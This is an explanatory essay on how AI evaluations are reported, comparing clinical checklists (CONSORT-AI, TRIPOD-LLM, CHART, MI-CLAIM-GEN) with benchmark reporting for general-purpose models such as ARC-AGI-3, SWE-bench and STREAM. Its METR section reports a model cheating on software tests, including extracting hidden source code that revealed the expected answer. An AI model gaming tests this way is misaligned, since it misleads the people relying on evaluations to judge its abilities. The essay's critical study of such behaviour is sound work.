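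In a simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases at five temperatures. When the cases included findings from a physical examination, the model's leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at temperature 0 and 89.4% at temperature 1. The average number of different diagnoses across the repetitions rose from 4.5 to about 26.

A prompt is the text that someone gives the model. Many products also have a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users usually don't see. A system prompt can set the reading level of the answers or tell the model to avoid certain topics, so two products built on the same model can give a patient quite different advice.

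Providers replace their models, often without a public record of the changes. "GPT-4" has covered several versions that perform differently. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice to parents about vitamin D, notes that a chatbot's name can stay the same while the underlying model changes. The route of access can also affect results. A chatbot's website may add a hidden system prompt or a web search, whereas researchers who connect their own software through an application programming interface (API) control more of the conditions.

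### CONSORT-AI scores for 74 trial reports

Ko and colleagues scored 74 reports of 73 randomised trials of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or other content) against the 14 items of CONSORT-AI. The trials had 24,150 participants, with a median of 100, and all but one report concerned a language model. The most common use was giving information to patients and the public (33 reports), followed by mental health support and help with clinical decisions (14 each). Half the reports covered an off-the-shelf product such as ChatGPT.

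The reviewers turned the requirements for each item in CONSORT-AI and its explanation into signalling questions. For example, the item on input eligibility has four questions, which cover the minimum requirements for the data and who judged eligibility, when and how. A report got credit for an item only if it satisfied every question that applied.

| CONSORT-AI item | Signalling questions | Fully reported |
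|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i): AI and type of model in title or abstract | 2 | 86.5% |
| 1a,b (ii): intended use in title or abstract | 2 | 98.6% |
| 2a (i): place in care and intended users | 2 | 79.7% |
| 4a (i): eligibility of participants | 1 | 89.2% |
| 4a (ii): eligibility of input data | 4 | 4.1% |
| 4b: integration at the site | Up to 2 | 28.4% |
| 5 (i): version | Up to 6 | 23.0% |
| 5 (ii): how researchers acquired and selected input | 3 | 12.2% |
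| 5 (iii): poor-quality or missing input | Up to 8 | 0% (0 of 72) |
| 5 (iv): human handling of input | 3 | 33.8% |
| 5 (v): output | 1 | 94.6% |
| 5 (vi): how output contributed to decisions | Up to 4 | 51.5% |
| 19: error analysis | 4, or 1 if there was no analysis | 36.5% |
| 25: access to the system or its code | 1 | 41.9% |

The all-or-nothing rule lowers the scores of items with many questions. If reports had a 70% chance of satisfying each question independently, 70% would pass an item with one question but only 24% would pass an item with four. Ko and colleagues therefore also calculated the average share of questions that reports satisfied. The average was 68.7% for human handling of input, so many papers that failed the item had supplied most of the information. It was 5.3% for poor-quality input, so the zero in the table isn't due only to the strict rule.

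The rule also makes it hard to compare these figures with those from older trials. The 23% for version is close to the 20% that Martindale and colleagues found, but a paper in Ko's review could state the exact version and still fail because it didn't say whether the version had changed during the trial. Items that don't apply are less of a problem here than in earlier reviews, because Ko and colleagues left them out of the calculation and they made up only nine of the 1,036 ratings.

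Ko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the signalling questions. Their two reviewers applied the questions consistently (kappa of 0.81), but another team could write different questions from the same checklist.

### Neglected items and items that don't fit

A low score could mean that authors ignored a reasonable requirement, which journals could enforce, or that the requirement makes little sense for a chatbot and needs to be rewritten. Ko and colleagues try to tell these cases apart, and they also look for important information that no requirement covers.

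They attribute two of the gaps to neglect: human handling of input (5 iv) and access to the system or its code (25). Their evidence is that the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI did better on these two items than the other 65, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The nine satisfied 64% of all applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest.

The three items on input data (4a ii, 5 ii and 5 iii) and the one on version (5 i) fit language models badly. Researchers can exclude a scan whose resolution is too low, but a chatbot's input doesn't exist until a participant types it, and nobody can screen each message in a long conversation before the model reads it. Ko and colleagues would keep the eligibility item but rewrite it so that authors state which languages the system accepts, how long a message can be, which clinical details it must contain and what users must not submit. If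 participants could type whatever they liked, authors would report this as a deliberate choice.

Ko and colleagues' scoring of item 5 (ii) is questionable. They gave full credit only when researchers had controlled the input, for example with a template or by having staff check and submit it. They gave no credit to a paper that clearly stated that participants typed freely, although a reader would know exactly how the input was produced. Their scoring therefore depended on how researchers ran the trial, which a reporting guideline isn't meant to judge.

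Their reading of "unavailable" input in item 5 (iii) is also too broad, because it includes confidential patient information that nobody should enter into a public chatbot. CONSORT-AI uses the word for missing data. Readers do need to know how a trial protected confidential information, and only eight reports addressed this even in part, but a separate item on privacy would be clearer.

Item 5 (i) falls short for language models much as it would for Epic's second sepsis model, because a version number doesn't fully identify the system. A product may combine a language model with a long system prompt and a program that searches hospital protocols, and changing any of these could change the advice. Ko and colleagues would replace the item with a full description of the model and the other components, the version and date of use, the route of access, the system prompt, and settings such as temperature.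 CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt or the settings, and only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt.

The requirements of these items make a persuasive case for rewriting them, but the adherence figures do not. Nine reports are too few to show that citing CONSORT-AI makes no difference to how well an item is reported. Trials of older kinds of AI also reported version and input quality badly, even though those items suited them well enough.

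Some of the other gaps look like ordinary neglect. Only 5 of the 37 reports on off-the-shelf products fully described how the system fitted into the trial setting (4b), compared with 12 of the 32 on customised systems. Ko and colleagues suggest that authors assume everyone knows how to use ChatGPT. But a report can easily say whether participants used a phone or a computer, and the device could affect the result.

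In the review, reports on systems for clinicians and reports on systems for the public differed most on how the output contributed to decisions (item 5 vi). All 23 clinician reports covered this item fully, but only 6 of the 38 public ones did. The item includes any training or instructions for interpreting the output. A patient probably won't notice that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose, as a doctor might, so readers need to know what the researchers told patients.

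### TRIPOD-LLM

Three newer guidelines cover much of what CONSORT-AI lacks. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest. It extends TRIPOD+AI from prediction models to studies that develop, adjust or evaluate a language model for any healthcare purpose.

The checklist has 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study. The rest depend on the research design and the task. The four designs are building a new model, developing methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating one in a healthcare setting. The tasks include classification, answering questions at length, summarising, translation and forecasting outcomes. Authors choose their designs and tasks on a website, which then lists the items that apply.

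For example, a team that tests whether an existing model can summarise discharge letters reports how it prepared the letters (item 10) and how it measured the quality of the summaries (7a). It can skip the item on probability thresholds (6e), which applies only to classification and forecasting.

Oddly, TRIPOD-LLM's item on temperature and other model settings (6c) applies to three of the designs but not to evaluations in healthcare settings, where the answers can affect patients. A hospital team that selected only that design would have no item on model settings, although authors can select more than one design. TRIPOD-LLM also keeps an item on poor-quality or unavailable input (19e), worded much like the CONSORT-AI item that Ko and colleagues consider a bad fit.

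Gallifant and colleagues developed the guideline quickly. They invited 56 people to a survey in spring 2024, and 26 replied, most of them from AI or related fields. To make up for this, they treat the checklist as a living document, with a panel that meets every three months to consider changes. Authors therefore have to cite the checklist version as well as the model version.

### CHART

CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) covers a narrower kind of study, in which researchers ask a chatbot health questions and rate its answers. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They first reviewed 137 such studies that appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. The developers then surveyed 531 people and held three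 meetings of a 48-member panel.

Its 12 items have 39 subitems, many of which cover the details needed to repeat an experiment. Authors provide the prompts (5b), how they accessed the chatbot (6a), the day, city and country of each query (6b) and all of the chatbot's answers (6d). They also state whether they started a new chat session for each question (6c). If they asked all 40 questions in one session, the earlier questions and answers could influence later answers, so a patient who asks only question 40 might get a different reply.

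CHART has no item on temperature. This matters little for studies of a public website, where users can't change the temperature, but some researchers use an API, which lets them set it. The statistical item does cover whether the researchers checked that the chatbot's answers were reproducible, so a careful paper might report that the answers varied without reporting the temperature that contributed to the variation.

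Huo and colleagues didn't design CHART for randomised trials. Until they finish an extension for these trials, they advise authors to use CHART alongside CONSORT. So many checklists now exist that *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers a guide to choosing among them.

### MI-CLAIM-GEN

*The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) revises a 2020 checklist for clinical AI to cover generative models. The paper describes no survey of outside experts. Like REFORMS, the revised checklist, MI-CLAIM-GEN, mixes advice on how to run a study with advice on how to report it.

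The advice on prompts is the most detailed of the three. Researchers should choose their prompt on one set of cases and test it on another. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, each prompt is really 80% accurate, and the prompts make unrelated errors. The best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck, so reporting only that score would mislead readers. Miao and colleagues therefore want authors to publish every prompt they tested, word for word, with its results. Readers can then also see whether small changes in wording had a large effect on the results.

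Contamination can also make a score misleading. Miao and colleagues warn that nearly all public datasets are in the training data of generative models, so a model may have been trained on the answers. This is the leakage problem that REFORMS addresses, but researchers who use a commercial model often can't check what it was trained on. TRIPOD-LLM partly addresses this by having authors report the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation (5c).

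MI-CLAIM-GEN also has authors identify what their score measures. Some automatic scores count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so "not correct" matches "correct" fairly well despite meaning the opposite. Other methods compare meanings, and a third kind of evaluation measures the effect on clinical work or patients.

The checklist is more lenient about sharing. Authors choose a tier of transparency, and the lowest is "no sharing of code or data". They can fill in that part of the form honestly and still leave readers unable to repeat the study.

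### How the three compare

| What authors report | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | MI-CLAIM-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task, target population and outcome in the title (1); intended input, user and human oversight (19d) | Aims, audience, comparison and outcome (2b) | Clinical problem, research question and type of output |
| Prompts | How researchers designed and chose them, and from what data (9a, 9b) | Sources and development (5a), and the prompts themselves (5b) | All prompts tested, in the highest tier of transparency |
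| Settings | Temperature, seed and others, for three of the four designs (6c) | No item | "Hyperparameters", without naming temperature |
| Version and date | Name, version and last training date (6a); date of use for closed models (7c) | Name, version and last update (3a); date of each query (6b) | The model and its other components; version and last update in the example model card |
| Human raters | Qualifications, instructions, demographics and agreement (7d) | Number and characteristics (7bi), and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating (7biii) | Experience, instructions and agreement |

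Human raters matter more for language models than for most diagnostic systems because there is often no biopsy or other definitive answer to check the output against. Suppose two doctors rate the same 100 answers and each calls 10 of them unsafe, but they pick different ones. They agree on 80% of the answers but on none of the unsafe ones. CHART has no item on agreement between raters, so a paper could follow it without reporting that agreement.

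The guidelines also differ in how they limit a claim. TRIPOD-LLM, like TRIPOD+AI, has authors discuss how the study's limitations affect generalisability (19b). CHART has them discuss strengths, limitations and implications. MI-CLAIM-GEN goes further with its model card, a one-page summary that includes the uses for which a model isn't suitable. The example card, for an invented model called Sepsis-GPT, rules out patients under 18, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems. These exclusions are similar to the REFORMS item on where findings shouldn't hold, but more useful on a ward because a doctor can check them against a particular patient.

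### How far authors comply

The largest set of figures comes from radiology. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 studies from the end of November 2022 to the end of 2024 and scored them on key elements from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in healthcare.

| Element | Studies that reported it |
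|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Whether the researchers used an API | 25.2% |
| Number of times they asked each question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

(The review's text gives 13.8% for the last row, while its table and abstract give 16.7%.)

Every paper named its model, but nearly three-quarters didn't identify the exact version. Repeating questions may matter just as much, because asking each question once doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. Fifty-one studies repeated their questions, and 28 of those analysed how consistent the answers were.

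Suh and colleagues also compared studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This drop does not show that the guideline worsened reporting or failed to improve it, because the later studies came out within about five months of its release and many were probably finished before then. The kinds of study also changed, with fewer using invented test data after July. Papers submitted in 2026 would provide a fairer test.

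Smaller reviews found similar gaps in reporting. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, one reported the system prompt, and one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out how the model was prompted and set up. Most described their background and aims adequately, but those sections are similar in any medical paper.

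Trial authors have barely begun to use the new guidelines. Of the 74 reports in Ko's review, one cited TRIPOD-LLM and 46 cited no reporting guideline. Reviewers have started to use the checklists, though not always as their developers intended. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* used MI-CLAIM-GEN to assess methodological rigour as well as transparency. This makes some sense because MI-CLAIM-GEN includes advice on methods, but it would make less sense for TRIPOD-LLM or CHART.

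The evidence on CHART so far is mostly individual papers that say they followed it. One of them, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, limits its claim unusually well. It says that its findings describe what the public versions of the chatbots produced during a defined period, and that readers shouldn't treat them as permanent rankings of the underlying models or as evidence about patient outcomes. CHART requires papers to report the dates that define this period, but none of its items requires them to state these limits.

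## What would transfer to the evaluation of general-purpose models

A study of chatbot advice on lung cancer covers one use and one kind of patient, so its results apply only within those limits. A general-purpose model isn't tied to a particular use or group of people. Developers usually announce a new model with its benchmark scores, and readers may take those scores as evidence about every kind of work.

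Most of the clinical reporting requirements also make sense for general-purpose models. Requirements to describe the test itself apply almost unchanged, but those about the people and purposes the test represents need a substitute, because researchers rarely draw benchmark tasks from a defined population of uses.

| Clinical requirement | Equivalent for a general-purpose model | How well it carries over |
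|---|---|---|
| Software version | Model version, reasoning setting and test date | Nearly unchanged |
| Setting and integration at the site | The software around the model during the test | Nearly unchanged |
| Outcome and reference standard | What counts as success, and the tests or answer key that decide it | Nearly unchanged |
| Error analysis | Causes of failures, and a check on successes | Nearly unchanged |
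| Confidence intervals | Intervals and number of runs | Nearly unchanged |
| Contexts where findings shouldn't hold | The same | Nearly unchanged |
| Target population | A defined range of tasks | Needs a substitute |
| Intended use | A named use or threat | Needs a substitute |
| Representative sample | Tasks drawn from the defined range | Needs a substitute |
| Participants and comparison group | The same | Directly, but only in trials of people using a model |

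### The harness as the setting

For a benchmark, the setting is mostly the harness, the software around the model during a test. The harness includes the prompts, the tools, the way the model stores information, and the limits on time or cost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's scores can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

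| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores from each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the ones people usually quote, but they come from different reasoning settings. With the same setting in both harnesses, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort changes scores a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. A developer who reported the reasoning setting but not the harness would therefore omit the factor that affects scores more.

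ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, so neither column is the true score. The second column matters more to a customer who will use those features. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code, and warns readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

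Leaving the harness out of reported scores misled people almost immediately. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, so the new model did improve, but part of the gap in the popular comparison came from the software around the model. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

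OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled its scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness. Results from a harness can understate or overstate the performance customers will get, and readers can judge which only if they know what the harness does.

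### What counts as success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

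METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

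The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 of 80) if those attempts are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon by the first method, shorter by the second and equal to it by the third.

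Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Clinical researchers face the same problem when they drop patients with unusable scans after a trial has begun.

The best way to score cheating depends on the question. Cheating should count as failure if the goal is working software, because a model that has copied the expected answer hasn't produced anything useful. But someone worried about what a model could do to a computer system might regard extracting hidden code as a skill in its own right, although a horizon of 270 hours would be an odd measure of it. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It also believes prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even with a precise definition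 of success, the result still depends on the harness.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Someone who read only the 11.3-hour figure would not realise that the conclusion rested mostly on other evidence.

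The requirement to report statistical uncertainty would transfer from medicine unchanged. METR published intervals for two of its estimates, but the practice is uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%, so a rival's score of 84% is weak evidence that the rival is better.

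### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and its fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests that the model can't see. Those tests are the reference standard, as a biopsy might be in a study of cancer detection.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered only one of the three faults its tests covered.

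The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, out of 500. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If those 82 rejected every honest solution and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so in that case better programming could have raised it by only about three points.

A model could still gain marks by reproducing memorized answers, which is a form of data leakage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter that it had memorized from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce original fixes or their details.

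These flaws remained despite careful review. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI later recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

The SWE-Bench Pro audit shows why an error analysis should include a model's successes. Human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, sometimes because lenient tests let incomplete fixes pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the reviewers' count, 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The earlier audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was poorly suited to finding lenient tests. The cheating attempts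 that METR reported would also have looked like successes to anyone who examined only the failures.

### One headline, item by item

In its launch announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who told OpenAI that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The table lists what a reader needs to know to judge how far these claims extend.

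| Requirement | For the 99.9% score |
|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, September 2026 |
| Harness | Provider Adapter (best Standard score: 62.7%) |
| Tasks | The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Outcome | A score that takes account of how many actions the player needs |
| Comparison | Median number of actions among people who completed each level |
| Uncertainty | No interval; 96.7% to 99.9% across six reasoning settings |
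| Error analysis | A description of how Astra solved games, but no classification of its failures |
| Exclusions | Open-ended goals and the complexity of the real world |

The claim of human parity comes from a different run than the 99.9% score, which Astra achieved at high effort. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Both runs used the Provider Adapter. The difference in scores is small, but 99.9% is the best of six results, which average 98.3%.

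The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it includes only the people who finished. Those who gave up would probably have needed more actions, so leaving them out makes the baseline harder to beat. Readers who weren't told about this exclusion would have underestimated the model.

A version of the claim that states its scope would be too long for a headline but would fit easily into the announcement. It might read: "In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. Its best score in the harness used to compare developers was 62.7%. Neither figure has an uncertainty interval, and neither measures how the model handles open-ended goals."

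ARC Prize supplied nearly all of this information itself. It also described the benchmark's scope as tightly bounded and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. REFORMS requires this kind of statement.

### Substitutes for a population and an intended use

A hospital manager can compare a study's patients with her own, but a law firm's manager can't relate a benchmark score to her firm's work unless she knows what range of work the questions represent, and often they don't represent any defined range. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their tasks from easily accessible sources and another 27.0% took some. (They later give 27.0% as the total for both groups.) Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

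Taking test questions from convenient sources can bias a result in ways that aren't obvious. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A diagnostic test that researchers have tried only on obvious cases has a similar problem.

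An evaluation of a general-purpose model can cover a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling tasks that represent the whole range a benchmark is supposed to cover. For example, a company could collect every request its staff sent to an AI assistant in one month, draw 500 at random and have experts grade the answers. The average score would then apply to that company's requests in that month. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling.

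One objection is that nobody can say what mix of tasks is right for a model with millions of possible users. Suppose a model handles 95% of emails well but only 50% of contracts. It scores 90.5% in an office where nine tasks in ten are emails and the rest are contracts, and 72.5% in one with equal numbers of each. Both figures are correct, just as the same medical test can have different predictive values in two clinics. Developers could address this by publishing the score for each kind of task, so that readers can apply their own mix.

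A harder objection is that past requests are a poor guide to future ones. People mostly ask a model for things they expect it to be able to do, so a better model will attract requests that earlier records don't contain. Random samples also miss rare but important cases. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a claim about how often it succeeds requires a representative sample from a defined range of tasks. Ruling out a dangerous ability is hardest, because poor results may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools.

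The other substitute is to test a model for one purpose and limit the claim to it. For tests of dangerous abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has developers describe a threat model, which covers the kind of person who might misuse the system, the form of misuse and the abilities that would help. The threat model serves much the same purpose as the intended use in a clinical paper, except that it describes a use the developer wants to prevent.

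A set of named uses shows readers which uses the evidence covers, which one overall score can't do. But people will also use a general-purpose model for things its developer never named, so even 50 well-tested uses would leave most uses untested. Developers can also choose the uses that suit their model best.

Naming a use doesn't show that a benchmark measures it, either. Bean and colleagues apply their own advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for that kind of mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. A multiple-choice test about laboratory work has a similar weakness, because choosing the right answer is different from doing the work.

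### Trials of people using a model

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving people a real task and randomly choosing who may use the model. These experiments, which AI researchers call human uplift studies, compare the model with tools people already have, such as internet search. The clinical guidelines need little adaptation for these studies because they have real participants and a control group.

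A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether mid-2025 models helped 153 novices complete hands-on tasks in a biology laboratory. Its result can't show how much the same models would help experienced biologists, or how much a 2026 model would help novices.

CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI already contain most of the items that a trial of a general-purpose model needs, including those on eligibility, training, software version and how often people used the system.

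The weak point of such a trial is that recruiting people, running the experiment and publishing the results takes months. By October 2026, the models in this trial were more than a year old. Researchers could test the old and new models on the same benchmark and use the difference to judge whether the trial's results still apply, but that would again raise the question of what the benchmark measures.

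### What the existing proposals require

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM, their standard for reports of chemical and biological benchmark tests. An assessor decides whether a developer's report satisfies each of STREAM's 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts, but they don't describe a vote like those used to develop the clinical checklists.

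Several criteria directly limit a claim. To meet them, developers identify the version they tested and say whether it is the one they released. They state which safeguards were active, how they prompted the model, what tools it had, and how much time or text they allowed it. They also report uncertainty estimates, the number of runs, and either results under other conditions or a statement that they tried none. ARC Prize's table of scores by harness and reasoning effort is a good example of reporting results under other conditions.

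STREAM is stricter than the clinical checklists about conclusions. Developers have to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered this in advance. For example, a developer who concludes that a model is safe to release would have to say which scores would have led to the opposite decision. STREAM also includes a prediction of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release. None of the main clinical checklists includes such a prediction, which is less necessary for a fixed diagnostic program.

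Like the clinical checklists, STREAM covers reporting, not the quality of the test. Its first version leaves out human uplift studies, except for preliminary advice in an appendix. STREAM lets developers withhold dangerous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the best result for any single test in each report.

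| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied | Applicable criteria |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Tests in the three reports fully satisfied 8 of the summary's 23 criteria at least once, and only partly satisfied another 8. No report satisfied the other 7. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

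All three reports appeared before STREAM, so we can't tell from them whether developers follow it. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the three companies for comment. They chose companies that were already relatively open, and some other companies published too little to score.

One of their examples shows how the format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which each question had one correct answer to pick. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers who saw only the first result might have concluded that the newer model was no better.

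Bean and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who create benchmarks. It has them define the ability they want to measure, state which aspects they left out, sample tasks properly, report uncertainty and analyse errors. It doesn't cover the model's version or the harness, so a benchmark could meet every requirement and still produce scores as hard to interpret as Astra's 99.9%. Someone reporting a new model's score would also need STREAM or something like it.

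Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured it. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who scored the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Official guidance covers some of the same topics. McCaslin and colleagues mention guidelines from the UK's AI Safety Institute on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. In August 2025, they thought no existing proposal covered the whole evaluation in a form developers could easily use in a model report.

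### Reporting without a journal

Clinical guidelines depend on journal editors, who often enforce them loosely. A developer that publishes a model report on its own website has no editor. It chooses the benchmarks, the harness, the headline result and the publication date. McCaslin and colleagues describe safety teams working under intense commercial time pressure, which is why one STREAM criterion covers how long the team had to consider its results before release.

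Outside evaluators help, but they often need the developer's permission to publish. Medical journal editors would be uneasy about a trial report that the drug's manufacturer could veto. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

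Developers also have an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI might benefit if SWE-bench Verified is retired, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source ones, look better. But OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in its own model and later withdrew its recommendation of a replacement benchmark. Its audit seems credible, though it would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

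Organisations that run benchmarks may be the closest equivalent to journal editors. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both harnesses and label each clearly. It could also refuse to list a score reported without the model's version or reasoning setting, much as a journal can refuse a paper submitted without a protocol. But ARC Prize controls only its own leaderboard, so a company can still announce only the higher score.

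Peer review does cover academic studies of language models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to expect authors to justify their benchmarks and metrics, and to ask for a revision if information about them is missing. It also warns that a popular benchmark isn't necessarily valid. Bean and colleagues similarly suggest that authors attach a completed checklist to their papers and explain any items they skipped. Neither measure applies to launch announcements, which aren't peer reviewed.

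Governments can require developers to report even when no journal is involved. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for developers to report the risks of using their own models internally. Anthropic, for example, used one model with advanced hacking-related abilities internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. These reports concern safeguards and remaining risks, so a company could submit a complete report and still advertise a benchmark score without naming the harness.
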